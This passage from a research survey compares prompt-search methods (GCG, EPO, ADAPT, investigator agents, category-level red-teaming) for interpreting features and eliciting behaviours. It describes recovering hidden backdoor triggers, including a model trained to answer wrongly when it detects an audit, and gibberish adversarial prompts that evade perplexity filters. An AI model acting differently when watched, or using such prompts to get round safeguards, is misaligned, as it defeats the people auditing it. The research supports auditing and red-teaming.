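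Fluency alone was not enough to activate a latent strongly. When GPT-4o wrote prompts by itself, using the latent's top dataset examples and an automatically generated description, the dataset examples activated the latent more strongly than GPT-4o's prompts did for 81.3% of latents.

Individual cases are better evidence about explanation than these win rates. The dataset examples for one latent suggested that it responds mainly to recent celebrities, but the EPO methods activated it more strongly with famous people from the past. Another latent responded mostly to the number "1". The EPO methods found this, but GPT-4o, relying on the latent's misleading description, did not. *evolutionary prompt optimization for sae feature* reports that one latent seemed to be about things being prohibited, but the optimized prompts were mostly about meetings, and the researchers concluded that their first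 interpretation was wrong.

These cases show that optimized text can correct an explanation, but not that the text had to be fluent. A reader could probably spot a repeated "1" in gibberish too. To establish that fluency helps, one would have to show that unreadable prompts for the same latents lead to worse explanations.

### How ADAPT searches

ADAPT combines the gradient-guided swaps of GCG with a search that builds text from the model's own predictions. For each latent, it does the following:

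1. Start from many single tokens and extend them with tokens that the model considers likely, either at the end or in the middle. Keep the versions with the highest activation.
2. Divide the best prompts into three groups that develop separately, so that one early success can't take over the whole search.
3. For 25 rounds, change tokens in one of two ways, chosen at random each time. One uses the gradient to propose swaps, and the other samples tokens from the model's predictions.
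4. After each round, keep the two best prompts in every group and give the remaining places to the prompts that improved most.
5. Return the prompt with the highest activation.

ADAPT's fluency penalty starts low and rises during the run. In round $t$, its weight is

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{1 + e^{-s(t - t_{\text{mid}})}},$$

where $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the round in which the weight reaches half its maximum and $s$ sets how sharply it rises. The maximum in these experiments was 3.

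Cardoso and colleagues tested search methods on 486 latents from six layers of Gemma 2 2B, comparing them only by raw activation at the last token, regardless of how natural the prompt was. GCG beat EPO for 63.2% of latents, and ADAPT beat GCG for 70.4%. BEAST, which only appends likely tokens and uses no gradients, performed about as well as EPO. It did slightly better than GCG in the last layers, so staying close to likely text doesn't always make a search weaker.

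They also tested whether a fluency penalty helps a search avoid dead ends. They added a constant penalty to GCG, with $\lambda$ set to 0.3, 1, 3 or 9, and ran it on 50 mostly difficult latents from the last three layers. Larger penalties led to lower activations. A penalty normally lowers activations somewhat, but any help in avoiding dead ends was too small to make up for the loss. The result is weaker evidence about ADAPT's own penalty, which leaves the early search almost unrestricted.

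### Why the rankings reverse

The two studies differ in which prompts they count and in how many attempts they give each method:

| | Graham and colleagues | Cardoso and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that count | Strongest between 3 and 9 nats | Strongest at any cross-entropy |
| GCG | Three searches with one prompt each | Six searches with one prompt each |
| EPO | Three searches with eight prompts each | One search with six prompts |
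| EPO beats GCG | 92.4% of latents | 36.8% of latents |

The fluency filter is the more obvious explanation. Only 124 of the 306 GCG prompts for the Gemma latents fell within the accepted range, and about a fifth of the latents had no prompts in that range. The published percentages are consistent with excluding those latents, so they probably didn't count as wins for EPO. For the other latents, the filter may have removed GCG's strongest prompt.

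But the filter probably accounts for only part of EPO's lead. Without it, EPO's prompts scored an average of 3.33 and GCG's 2.18, close to the 3.11 and 2.11 with it. EPO's average even includes the weak prompts it keeps for their fluency. GCG seems to have searched poorly in this set-up, probably because it developed one prompt at a time while EPO developed eight.

In the ADAPT study, the allocation favoured GCG. GCG had six independent attempts, of which the best was reported, while EPO's six prompts soon became minor variations on one another. Suppose a single attempt has a 30% chance of finding a strong prompt. The chance that at least one of six independent attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.7^6$, or 88%. Six similar prompts have a much smaller advantage over one. EPO also spread its prompts over penalty weights from 0.1 to 15, so none was optimized for strength alone. Cardoso and colleagues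 attribute much of EPO's poor showing to this difference.

The ranking can change even within ContextBench. When Graham and colleagues optimized for the average activation over the whole prompt, GCG beat EPO for 68.4% of latents despite the fluency filter. That comparison used 2,391 GCG prompts, up from 306, and 1,196 EPO prompts. The extra GCG prompts may explain part of the change, but the new target may also suit GCG better.

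GCG and EPO performed about equally on a larger model. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) used both to search for text that reproduces given activations in Qwen3.6-27B. Average cosine similarity to the target was 0.39 for GCG and 0.40 for EPO, both about 0.17 below the best match in 10 million tokens of real text. EPO's large lead over dataset examples in ContextBench therefore doesn't hold for every model and target.

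### What the human ratings measure

A higher activation doesn't necessarily make a prompt more informative, so Cardoso and colleagues also asked three people to rate prompts for 60 latents. Fifty were the difficult latents from the penalty experiment, and ten were latents that a prompt had activated more strongly than any dataset example had. For each latent, the raters saw an explanation, the top dataset examples and, in random order, one prompt each from GCG, GCG with $\lambda = 1$, and ADAPT. They rated each prompt from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matched the examples). Agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.650, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

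The penalty did not significantly improve the ratings. For plain GCG, activation and rating correlated at 0.645, and prompts that beat the dataset examples were mostly easy to interpret despite being gibberish. This is good evidence that people can recognize the pattern in a prompt even when it isn't fluent.

However, recognizing a pattern is easier than discovering it, and the raters had already read an explanation written by the researchers. One of the raters was also one of the researchers. Someone who knows that a latent responds to magnets can find "magnetism" in a string of fragments, but fluent text might help more when a reader doesn't know this and has to decide which fragments matter. The scale also gives a lower rating to a prompt whose pattern differs from the dataset examples. ContextBench's prompt about past celebrities might have lost a point for this difference, even though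 the difference made it useful.

The penalty may also have been too weak to test the idea properly. With $\lambda = 1$, lowering a prompt's cross-entropy from 12 to 6 nats per token improves the objective only as much as six more units of activation would. Latents in the last layers tend to have much higher activations than those in earlier layers, so the penalty may have done little to make their prompts more fluent.

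The correlation compares different latents, so it doesn't show that raising a given latent's activation makes its prompts clearer. A latent that responds to one distinctive word, for example, may be both easy to activate and easy to recognize.

ADAPT's prompts are better evidence on that point because they got significantly higher ratings than GCG's for the same latents. But ADAPT also starts from likely text, samples many of its replacements from the model's predictions, and penalizes unnatural prompts late in the run, so the higher ratings could come from stronger activation, more natural text, or both. The study gives a reason not to apply a heavy penalty from the start, but it doesn't show that fluency is useless.

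### Descriptions written from fluent text

De Schamphelaere and colleagues came closer to testing explanations directly. They trained a copy of Qwen3.6-27B to take a direction in activation space and write text that activates it. They first taught the copy to reproduce real passages, then rewarded it for matching the direction. The reward had no term for fluency, but the texts were slightly more probable than real passages under a separate language model. Choosing the best of 64 texts instead of one at random improved the match to the direction without making the text less fluent.

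They then tried the method on 512 latents. The best of eight generated texts activated 89% of them and beat the strongest example from 10 million tokens of real text for 31%. To test explanations, they had one language model write a description of each latent from a set of examples, and another use the description to decide which new passages would activate the latent. Using descriptions written from the generated texts, the second model identified only 38% of the passages that activated the latent, compared with 71% using descriptions written from real text. It was better at rejecting passages that didn't activate the latent, so the descriptions from generated texts were accurate but too narrow.

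De Schamphelaere and colleagues attribute the gap to a lack of variety, since training rewarded each text for matching the direction but not for differing from the others. Choosing a more varied set of the model's texts did not close the gap. Dataset examples can also lack variety. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) reports that the examples with the strongest activations are often very similar, which leads the model writing the description to focus on superficial wording. Adding randomly chosen passages with weaker activations encouraged broader descriptions.

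The generated texts did much better on *steering vectors*, directions that researchers add to a model's activations to push its output towards a concept. A language model saw eight texts and picked the concept from ten options. It was right for 95.8% of 334 vectors with generated texts and 61.4% with real ones. This task requires only the general idea, while the latent task requires predicting which ordinary passages activate a latent. Real text probably has an advantage in the latent task because the test passages are also real text.

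This experiment mainly compares two kinds of readable text. The closest it has to a less fluent alternative is the output of a natural-language autoencoder, a model trained to describe an activation well enough for another network to reconstruct it. This output was far less probable than ordinary text, yet descriptions based on it were about as good as those based on the fluent generated texts. The result is only weak evidence that fluency matters little, since the autoencoder's output is still much easier to read than GCG's fragments.

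### Latents with one meaning and neurons with several

The disagreement may also depend on the kind of feature. EPO's first experiments used neurons, while ADAPT's used latents, which are more likely to have one meaning. If a latent responds only to dog breeds, any prompt that activates it strongly should contain something related to them, and a reader can recognize "poodle" and "terrier" among fragments. If a neuron responds to both dog breeds and tax forms, an unrestricted search may mix the two and leave the reader looking for a connection that doesn't exist. Latents might therefore need less regularization than neurons, though neither study compared the two.

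The neurons that Thompson and colleagues examined only partly support the idea that fluent prompts explain a feature better. The "example" neuron has one main meaning above an activation of 5 but several below it. A fluency penalty lowers activation, so it could move the search into the range where the neuron has several meanings. Their layer 3 neuron had no clear theme even at its highest activations, although EPO had penalized unnatural text throughout. For such neurons, separate prompts for each meaning would probably help more than more fluent prompts.

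Latents also don't always have a single meaning. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) finds that different concepts share fewer latents than they do neurons, but some latents still respond to several concepts. Concepts shared latents less in autoencoders with about 65,000 latents than in those with 16,000, the size that ADAPT's experiments used. For latents with several meanings, *SAGE* (2025) uses an AI agent to propose several explanations and test each one on new text.

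A fluency penalty may add little for latents that respond to only a few tokens. In *evolutionary prompt optimization for sae feature*, one latent related to warnings about explicit material seemed to depend only on the tokens just before it activated. The researchers note that a larger penalty easily makes the earlier text in such prompts more fluent, but that this text does little to help interpret the latent.

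### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive experiment would vary fluency while keeping the search and the strength of the prompts as similar as possible. Researchers could run the same search on a few hundred latents and neurons, with and without a fluency penalty, using the same starting prompts and number of attempts. They would then choose sets of prompts with similar activations but very different cross-entropies. The sets should be equally varied, since narrow examples lead to narrow descriptions.

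People or language models would then describe each feature from one set of prompts, without seeing its dataset examples or any earlier explanation. The researchers would test whether each description predicts which new passages activate the feature, using passages from several collections and both strong and weak activations. They would also test whether the description predicts the effect of small edits, such as replacing a recent celebrity with an older one. They would write new texts, some that fit the description and some that don't, and measure the difference in activation. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a similar difference between strongly and weakly activating texts.

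Comparing fluent and non-fluent prompts with matched activations would show whether fluency itself helps. In practice, fluent prompts usually activate the feature less, so the experiment should also compare the strongest prompts that each search finds. Fluent prompts might explain a feature better when activations are equal but worse when their activations are lower, in which case the best choice would depend on how much fluency reduces the activation of that feature.

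## Unreadable and fluent prompts that trigger a behaviour

A search that targets a model's output, unlike one that targets a latent, can succeed through many different mechanisms. For example, a prompt might make a model answer a science question wrongly by containing a hidden password, inserting a different question, or confusing the model, and all three would count as successes. A prompt that triggers a behaviour therefore reveals less about the behaviour's cause than the strength of the effect suggests.

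### Evil twins

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, found unreadable strings that have nearly the same effect as ordinary requests. They took a request such as "Name two ways to aerate soil" and had a model answer it 100 times. They then used GCG, which swaps one token at a time, to search for another prompt that would make those 100 answers as probable as possible.

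They measured how well a new prompt $p$ imitates the original $p^*$ with a KL divergence, this time between two distributions over answers $a$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim P(\cdot \mid p^*)}\left[\ln P(a \mid p^*) - \ln P(a \mid p)\right].$$

The divergence is zero if both prompts give every answer the same probability. Since the first logarithm doesn't depend on $p$, making the sampled answers more probable is the same as lowering the estimated divergence.

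For the soil request, the search found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", with a divergence of 3.7 nats. GPT-4 saw the same answers and guessed that the prompt was "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", which scored much worse, at 19.4 nats. These figures are totals over whole answers, so in a 100-token answer, 3.7 nats would make each token about 4% less probable than under the original prompt, and 19.4 nats would make each about 18% less probable. GPT-4's version reads well but omits the number of ways, which the garbled prompt includes as "két", the Hungarian word for "two".

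The strings often work on other models too. GPT-4 rated each model's answers to 100 of the strings on a three-point scale. It gave the top rating to 71 answers from Vicuna-7B, the model used in the search, 75 from Google's Gemini Pro and 36 from Claude 3 Haiku. These results would be unlikely if the strings only exploited a quirk of Vicuna.

To get more readable twins, the researchers added a fluency term, so that the search maximized

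$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln P(a_i \mid p) + \lambda \ln P(p).$$

Adding a fluency term produced prompts with fewer strange tokens, but they imitated the originals less well. In a comparison on 100 requests, the prompt found without the term was closer to the original 70% of the time. Another method banned the roughly 15,000 of 32,000 tokens that did not appear in a collection of English text. This removed the odd characters without significantly changing how closely the prompts matched the originals, but the prompts were still mostly gibberish.

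The original request is fluent and has a divergence of exactly zero, so the best possible match is readable. With a small enough $\lambda$, a perfect search would return the original request or something very close to it. The 70% is therefore due to an imperfect search rather than to fluency itself. The penalty made the match worse, perhaps by preventing the search from passing through gibberish on the way to a better prompt.

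Individual comparisons also depend on where each search started, which was one of five guesses by GPT-4, chosen at random. For "When were atomic weapons first used?", the search with the fluency term started at 6.3 nats and ended at 0.7, while the one without it started at 28.3 and ended at 4.4. Such differences in starting point should mostly average out over 100 requests.

### A penalty that raised accuracy

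An earlier experiment had the opposite result. *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2022) introduced FluentPrompt, a method for finding a short text that helps GPT-2 Large classify reviews and news stories. To classify a film review, for instance, the researchers give GPT-2 the optimized prompt, the review and the words "It was", then check whether "positive" or "negative" is the more probable next word.

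FluentPrompt moves the prompt's embeddings along the gradient, adds random noise, and replaces each embedding with that of the nearest real token. The table compares ten-token prompts found with and without a fluency penalty. Log-perplexity is cross-entropy in nats per token.

| Task | Accuracy, no penalty | Accuracy, penalty | Log-perplexity, no penalty | Log-perplexity, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
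| Film reviews | 87.55% | 88.86% | 13.75 | 9.86 |
| Amazon reviews | 75.31% | 86.37% | 14.32 | 10.44 |
| News topics | 74.56% | 76.43% | 15.04 | 10.13 |

The penalty improved both measures on every task. Adding a second term to the objective could never improve the first if the search always found the best prompt, but a penalty can help an imperfect search by keeping it away from bad regions. That seems to have happened with the Amazon reviews, where the unpenalized search chose ten tokens and did slightly worse than the model's 75.8% accuracy with no prompt.

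An evil twin has to reproduce the probabilities of whole answers, so small changes in wording can matter, whereas a classification prompt only has to make the correct label more probable than the others, which many texts can do. FluentPrompt also maximizes the log-probability of the correct label rather than accuracy, so a prompt can do worse on one and better on the other.

The comparison somewhat favours the penalty, because Shi and colleagues tried five penalty weights and reported the best, which was also the smallest (0.003). Even at that weight, the prompts averaged about 10 nats per token, a perplexity of around 20,000, so most were far from fluent. The experiment is good evidence that a very light penalty can help a search, but weaker evidence that readable prompts work better.

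Some of the five-token prompts are much more readable. One for film reviews is "Kubrick, "The Shining" and has a perplexity of 13.1. Its accuracy on this task is 87.5%, almost the same as the 87.6% for a gibberish prompt with a perplexity above a million. Accuracy with no prompt is 66.5%.

But a reader could not guess from a film title why the prompt works. Shi and colleagues found two likely reasons. Good prompts tend to be about the right subject, and they correct the model's preference for one label. They measured this preference by giving the model a neutral text, "This is a movie review", and computing the entropy of its label probabilities. A model that gives "positive" 90% has an entropy of 0.33 nats, while an even split has 0.69. Higher entropy went with higher accuracy on all three tasks, with rank correlations of 0.61, 0.75 and 0.43. A prompt like "disappointing" may work by making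 "positive" less likely before the model reads the review.

A further search for prompts with these two properties, which used no correct labels, reached accuracies of 88.2% on film reviews, 85.3% on Amazon reviews and 68.0% on news, all well above the results with no prompt. The two properties therefore probably account for much of a prompt's effect on accuracy. None of the prompts found described the task, so a prompt can be readable without explaining the behaviour it causes.

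### Whether gibberish comes from a missing prior

Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, argue that searches return gibberish because their objective leaves out how plausible the prompt is. They tested this on 371 pairs of questions and answers. Given only an answer $a$, such as "Roger Federer", the task was to find a question $q$ that leads a small Llama model to it. By Bayes' rule,

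$$P(q \mid a) \propto P(a \mid q)\,P(q),$$

which is the reweighted prior from earlier, with the log-probability of the answer as the strength and $\beta = 1$.

They sampled questions rather than searching for the single best one. Their sampler proposes replacing, inserting or deleting a token, then randomly accepts or rejects the change, with probabilities chosen so that over a long run questions appear in proportion to $P(q \mid a)$. It starts from a question written by a second model, which they trained to generate questions from answers.

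GCG with no prior made the answers more probable than the real questions did, but its prompts were gibberish. The sampled questions were the most fluent of any method and made the answers slightly less probable than the real questions did. They did not always work. In one example, the real question was what the two sides in the First World War were called, but the sampled question led to "France".

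The missing prior is only part of the explanation. GCG with the prior in its objective still produced gibberish when it started from random tokens. When it started from the backwards model's question with the same objective, the fluency of its prompts largely overlapped with that of real questions, and it came close to the sampler on both measures. A search that changes one token at a time may never reach a fluent prompt from a random start, even if the prior rewards fluency.

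### What models take from unreadable text

A string that looks meaningless to a person may still contain information a model can use. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, searched for garbled versions of sentences that two models could translate back into the originals. They gave the garbled text to five other models and asked ordinary questions about it. Some texts were about invented people and companies, so the models could not answer from memory. Others were easy mathematics problems.

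| Text | Invented facts | Easy mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 88% |
| Garbled by the search | 80% | 54% |
| Words shuffled, symbols added | 54% | 27% |

The last row is the starting point of the search and shows that models can answer many questions from scrambled keywords alone. The search added about 26 percentage points on each task, so it found something beyond the keywords. But the results were much worse when Duan and colleagues removed the original words from the search, so the garbled strings are better described as badly damaged English than as a private language.

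They also deleted tokens one at a time and found that words from the original text affected the model's final activations most, while the other tokens had little effect. The activations also became more like those for the original text after the model processed the question. A garbled string may therefore have a clear meaning next to one question and a different effect next to another.

*Evil twins are not that evil* examines ten-token strings that make a model continue with one exact phrase. Besides the removable tokens described earlier, it identifies three kinds:

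- The last token is almost impossible to change, and it usually leads naturally into the continuation.
- Keywords have some connection to the meaning of the continuation, and only similar words can replace them.
- Fillers have to be there, but many unrelated tokens would do as well.

Swapping a keyword sometimes has a predictable effect. One garbled string containing "Phoenix" leads to a phrase about the largest city in Arizona, and replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" makes the phrase about the largest city in Canada. Such clean cases are uncommon, as only about 3% of the swaps changed exactly one word of the continuation. In 59% of those, the new token was closer in meaning to the new keyword than to the old one.

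The same researchers could also remove an average of 61% of the tokens from real sentences without changing the continuation, and the last token again mattered most. When only a few words determine the continuation, a search can fill the other positions with almost anything.

The evidence on fillers is mixed. Melamed and colleagues replaced tokens with a marker for unknown text and found that this generally changed the output more for evil twins than for ordinary prompts. They concluded that even the strange tokens matter. This finding may be compatible with the evidence for fillers, because a token that many others could replace might still be hard to replace with one particular marker. Their test was also stricter, because it measured changes in the whole distribution of answers rather than whether one continuation stayed the same.

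Similar outputs can also come from different internal states. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, trained simple classifiers on a model's activations and found that a small number of neurons was enough to distinguish optimized prompts from the natural ones they imitated. They then set the most distinctive neurons to zero, expecting this to disrupt the optimized prompts more. In most layers, it disrupted both kinds about equally, so these neurons are not a pathway that only optimized prompts rely on. Still, the model may process an optimized prompt differently from an ordinary request that produces a similar output, so a researcher who wants to know how it handles the ordinary request should study that request itself.

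### Searching for hidden triggers

An auditor looking for bad behaviour often doesn't know what the bad output will be. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, therefore search for a prompt $x$ and an output $o$ at the same time. The objective of their method, ARCA, is roughly

$$\phi(x, o) + \mu \ln P(o \mid x).$$

The auditor chooses the score $\phi$, which might be high when the prompt is polite and the output is insulting. The score can also reward natural prompts. The second term favours outputs that the model would produce from the prompt, and $\mu$ sets its weight.

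The usefulness of the search depends heavily on $\phi$. If $\phi$ only requires an insulting output, the search may return a prompt that is itself an insult or that contains instructions for what to say. Such a prompt would meet the objective, but the auditor would learn nothing new from it.

ContextBench shows how searches can fail in a case where researchers know the right answer. Graham and colleagues trained a model to show a behaviour in response to a hidden trigger, rewarded each search for bringing out that behaviour, then checked whether its prompts contained the trigger. In the password tests described earlier, neither EPO nor GCG recovered a password longer than one token. EPO did better on the one-token password, 5.1% to 2.5%, but with about 50 prompts per method that difference is one or two prompts, so it isn't evidence that fluency helps.

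Broader triggers were also hard to find. One model gives wrong answers when a system log in the prompt suggests that it is being audited. The researchers mixed each of EPO's prompts with three real triggers, and GPT-4o picked out EPO's prompt every time. Another model prints a hostile phrase when it reads news headlines from July 2023 or later. EPO's prompts sometimes mentioned relevant subjects, such as the war in Ukraine, but GPT-4o rated their resemblance to such headlines at an average of only 1.1 out of 10, compared with 0 for GCG's prompts.

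The searches found other ways to cause the bad output. Some of EPO's prompts added a new question before the real one, and others contained instructions for an unrelated task. One was an ordinary-looking sentence with no apparent connection to the trigger or the question. All of these satisfied the objective because it rewarded wrong answers regardless of the reason. A stronger fluency penalty would not prevent this, since a distracting question can be fluent.

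Changing the target helped far more. Graham and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that finds a direction in the model's activations, to recognize the auditing trigger from known examples. When EPO maximized the activation along that direction instead of the wrong answers, its prompts were much closer to real triggers and caused wrong answers in nearly 100% of cases. A probe can respond to a prompt that looks only a little like an audit, so the search can improve the prompt gradually, while the output may hardly change until several clues are present.

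So for this trigger, the main obstacle was the objective, and EPO could find suitable text once it had a good one. The result is less useful for a real audit, because training the probe required examples of the trigger that the auditor would be trying to find. The researchers reported this test only for the auditing trigger, and a probe might not help as much with a password, where half the phrase may mean nothing to the model.

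Thompson and Sklar (2024) found in *FLRT* that a search for adversarial prompts can produce fluent ones that still trigger bad behaviour at a high rate.

### Reachable and likely behaviour

An unreadable trigger proves that at least one input produces the behaviour, which refutes any claim that training has removed it completely. Unreadable triggers also matter wherever attackers can get gibberish past a perplexity filter.

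Finding a gibberish prompt that triggers a behaviour doesn't prove that users will encounter the behaviour, because a single string adds practically nothing to the total probability of the inputs that cause it. The same is true of a fluent trigger that works only with its exact wording.

However, an unreadable trigger doesn't show that the behaviour is rare. Every evil twin began as an ordinary request, so users could easily produce the same behaviour. Someone who saw only the garbled string about soil might wrongly conclude that the model gives gardening advice only in response to nonsense. A string that triggers something harmful could likewise have a readable counterpart that nobody has found yet.

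A developer can look for a fluent prompt that causes the same behaviour as an unreadable string by removing and replacing tokens to see which matter, then writing ordinary requests that contain the same ideas. If those requests also cause the behaviour, users may well run into it. If they don't, the string may work only because of its exact tokens, but a few failed attempts can't establish this. For example, the searches in ContextBench missed every password longer than one token, even though those passwords existed.

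## Searching for failures among requests users would plausibly send

The searches in the previous section mostly build prompts token by token and penalize the unnatural ones. A developer can instead have a language model that has learned from real requests write the candidates, so that nearly all of them are readable. Naturalness then means how likely such a model is to write the request. This differs from how often users would send it, which these methods only partly estimate.

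### Investigator agents

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained language models called investigators to write prompts that bring out a given behaviour in a target model. EPO starts a new search for every target, whereas with an investigator most of the computation happens during training, and it can then write prompts for targets it hasn't seen.

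In the simplest version, the behaviour is one exact response $y$. Let $p_m$ be the target model and $p_\theta(x \mid y)$ the investigator's distribution over prompts. Training aims to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}[\ln p_m(y \mid x)] + \beta_1\,\mathrm{Entropy}(p_\theta) - \beta_2\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}[-\ln p_m(x)].$$

The first term measures strength, the second rewards variety, and the third penalizes prompts that are improbable under the target model. With both weights at 1, the ideal investigator samples prompts in proportion to $p_m(x)\,p_m(y \mid x)$. BayesPrompt samples from the same reweighted prior but needs a separate run for each answer.

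Training has three stages:

1. Collect the target model's responses to a large set of existing prompts, then train the investigator to predict each prompt from its response.
2. Have the investigator write several prompts for each target response, and train it to prefer the ones that make that response more probable.
3. Repeat the second stage several times, each time penalizing prompts that the earlier versions would have written.

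The third stage exists because the second often converges on a single trick, asking the target model to repeat the desired text. Li and colleagues measured the effect on 4,096 passages that Llama 3.1 8B wrote to continue web text. Higher numbers are better in every column.

| Investigator | Average strength | Strength of best attempt | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| After stage 1 | −1.229 | −0.844 | 0.897 |
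| After stage 2 | −0.922 | −0.621 | 0.400 |
| Four rounds combined | −1.150 | −0.528 | 1.432 |

Stage 2 made the average prompt stronger but cut variety by more than half. The combined investigator's average prompt was weaker than Stage 2's, but its best attempts were the strongest of all, probably because it had several strategies to draw on.

Li and colleagues also handled behaviours that they could only describe in words. One model writes a response that fits the description, and the investigator then writes a prompt that leads to that response. In one test, they tried to get Llama to endorse 3,600 wrong answers to common questions. With 25 attempts at each, the combined investigator succeeded for 85.2%. An investigator with only the first stage of training succeeded for 81.7%, so most of the success came from training on which kinds of prompt precede which kinds of response, and from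 having 25 attempts.

These rates are somewhat uncertain because Llama also judged its own responses. One successful prompt was a natural question about how matadors provoke bulls. Another was a first-person account of turning into a vampire, which Llama continued as a story. As judge, Llama counted the story as endorsing the claim that vampire bites create vampires, though most readers would call it fiction. When the targets were harmful requests, the successful prompts were readable but often asked openly for the harmful content, so they are weak evidence of what ordinary users will encounter.

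### A usable score for behaviours that almost never appear

An investigator can't learn from successes that are too rare to appear in its samples. Suppose a model shows some behaviour in one of every 8,000 responses to one prompt and one of every 1.2 million responses to another. The first prompt elicits the behaviour about 150 times as often, but if the investigator samples 16 responses to each, it will almost certainly get no successes from either.

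Transluce, a non-profit research lab, introduced the *propensity bound* (PRBO) in 2025 to solve this problem. Schwettmann explains in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* that the method samples responses from a separate proposal model, which gives a smoother reward. The proposal model shows the behaviour more readily than the target, and the reward corrects for that difference.

Let $p_M(y \mid x)$ be the target model, $q(y \mid x)$ the proposal model, and $S(x,y)$ a score for how well a response shows the behaviour. With a weight $\alpha$ on the score, the derivation is

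$$\ln \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_M}\!\left[e^{\alpha S}\right] = \ln \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p_M(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\,e^{\alpha S}\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\!\left[\alpha S + \ln p_M(y \mid x) - \ln q(y \mid x)\right].$$

The equality uses *importance sampling*, which draws responses from a different model and weights each by its probability under the target divided by its probability under that model. The inequality is Jensen's, since the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. *Importance Weighting and Variational Inference* (2018) gives the same two steps in general form. The reward for one sampled response is the expression inside the last average, as described in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026).

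If $S$ is 0 for a response that fully shows the behaviour and strongly negative for any other, the left-hand side is close to the logarithm of the behaviour's probability. Suppose only one response counts as the behaviour and the proposal model always produces it. For the two prompts above, the target model's probabilities of producing that response are about $e^{-9}$ and $e^{-14}$, so a single sample gives each prompt its exact score, −9 or −14. The investigator can then tell which prompt is more likely to elicit the behaviour without having seen the target model misbehave.

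The bound is less accurate when a behaviour can take many forms. If 100 equally likely responses would show the behaviour but the proposal model produces only one of them, the score is too low by ln 100, or 4.6 nats. This gap is the KL divergence between the proposal and the target model's distribution over responses that show the behaviour. A low score may therefore mean that the behaviour is rare or that the proposal model is a poor match for that distribution.

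A later version also samples one response $y_p$ from the target model and uses

$$\max\{\mathrm{PRBO},\ \alpha S(x, y_p)\} - \ln 2.$$

This is still a lower bound, because the average of two positive numbers is at least half the larger one. The proposal's response provides the signal while successes are rare, and the target's own response becomes useful once the investigator has found good prompts.

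To estimate the probability itself and not just a lower bound, a developer can average the importance weights without taking logarithms. But a few samples can get enormous weights if the proposal model gives too little probability to some of the ways the behaviour can happen. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, built a proposal model by slightly altering the target model's parameters, with a penalty that grows when the importance weights become unstable. For events rarer than one in ten million in GPT-2 Small, 95% of estimates were within about 1.2 orders of magnitude of the truth, using 128 samples each after training.

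Both methods examine how a model responds to a given prompt. Transluce's agents found open-weight models encouraging self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts, according to the lab's summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page. But Schwettmann says these techniques don't show how likely such situations are in real use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes this as a common criticism of any work that finds bad behaviour by deliberately looking for it.

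### Searching over kinds of request

*Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem by searching for categories of requests instead of single requests. A category is a short description such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." Its probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the requests that fit it, so it can be appreciable even when each request's probability is negligible, as with the invoice summaries earlier. If $10^{47}$ different requests fit a category and each has a probability of $10^{-52}$, the category makes up one in 100,000 requests. Roger's seed proposal also targets this total probability, by limiting how many simulated requests a search may choose from.

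The method needs four models:

- A category generator writes descriptions of the kinds of request that people send.
- A query generator writes requests that fit a description.
- A reward model scores how badly a response violates some principle, such as "The assistant should not be sexist."
- A filter model scores how innocent a request is.

To train the two generators, Rahn and colleagues collected 1.4 million requests from public datasets, mostly conversations with chatbots. Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed ten attributes of each request, covering its content, tone, style and formatting. The researchers used small subsets of these attributes as categories.

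To score a category, the search generates 16 requests that fit it, gets a response to each from the target model, and averages the reward model's scores. With the filter on, a request that asks too openly for bad behaviour gets the minimum score, however bad the response is. Raising the filter's threshold restricts the search to more innocent requests.

Rahn and colleagues developed two algorithms to find high-scoring categories. One of them, *Category-Level RL* (CRL), trains the category generator with reinforcement learning but leaves the query generator unchanged. The search therefore controls the kind of request but not its exact wording, which keeps the requests realistic and fairly varied.

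*Query-Category Iteration* (QCI) changes no weights. It works like this:

1. Write requests for many random categories, and keep the five that led to the worst responses.
2. Ask Claude 3.7 Sonnet what those five have in common, and use its answer as the new category.
3. Write more requests, some from subsets of that category's attributes and some from random categories.
4. Keep the five worst cases found so far and return to step 2.

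Because a run can quickly get stuck on whatever it found first, Rahn and colleagues do 15 in parallel.

### How much the targeted search gains

The baseline is random sampling, which scores categories from the untrained category generator and keeps the best one. Each method could send 102,400 requests to the target model, enough for random sampling to score 6,400 categories, so the baseline is a large best-of-$n$ search. The table gives the average score of the best category for Llama 3.1 8B.

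| Principle | Random | CRL | QCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse | 0.38 | 9.80 | 6.55 |
| AI supremacy | 2.87 | 11.7 | 10.9 |
| Conspiracy theories | 0.16 | 10.4 | 9.14 |
| Illegal activity | −2.25 | 3.21 | 1.58 |
| Personal history | 2.32 | 9.99 | 9.55 |
| Physical form | 3.15 | 8.73 | 7.60 |
| Racism | −2.25 | 7.12 | 6.00 |
| Religious discrimination | −0.90 | 4.84 | 5.32 |
| Self-preservation | −1.10 | 7.73 | 6.22 |
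| Sexism | −0.92 | 8.85 | 6.91 |
| Torture and cruelty | −1.44 | 5.75 | 3.50 |
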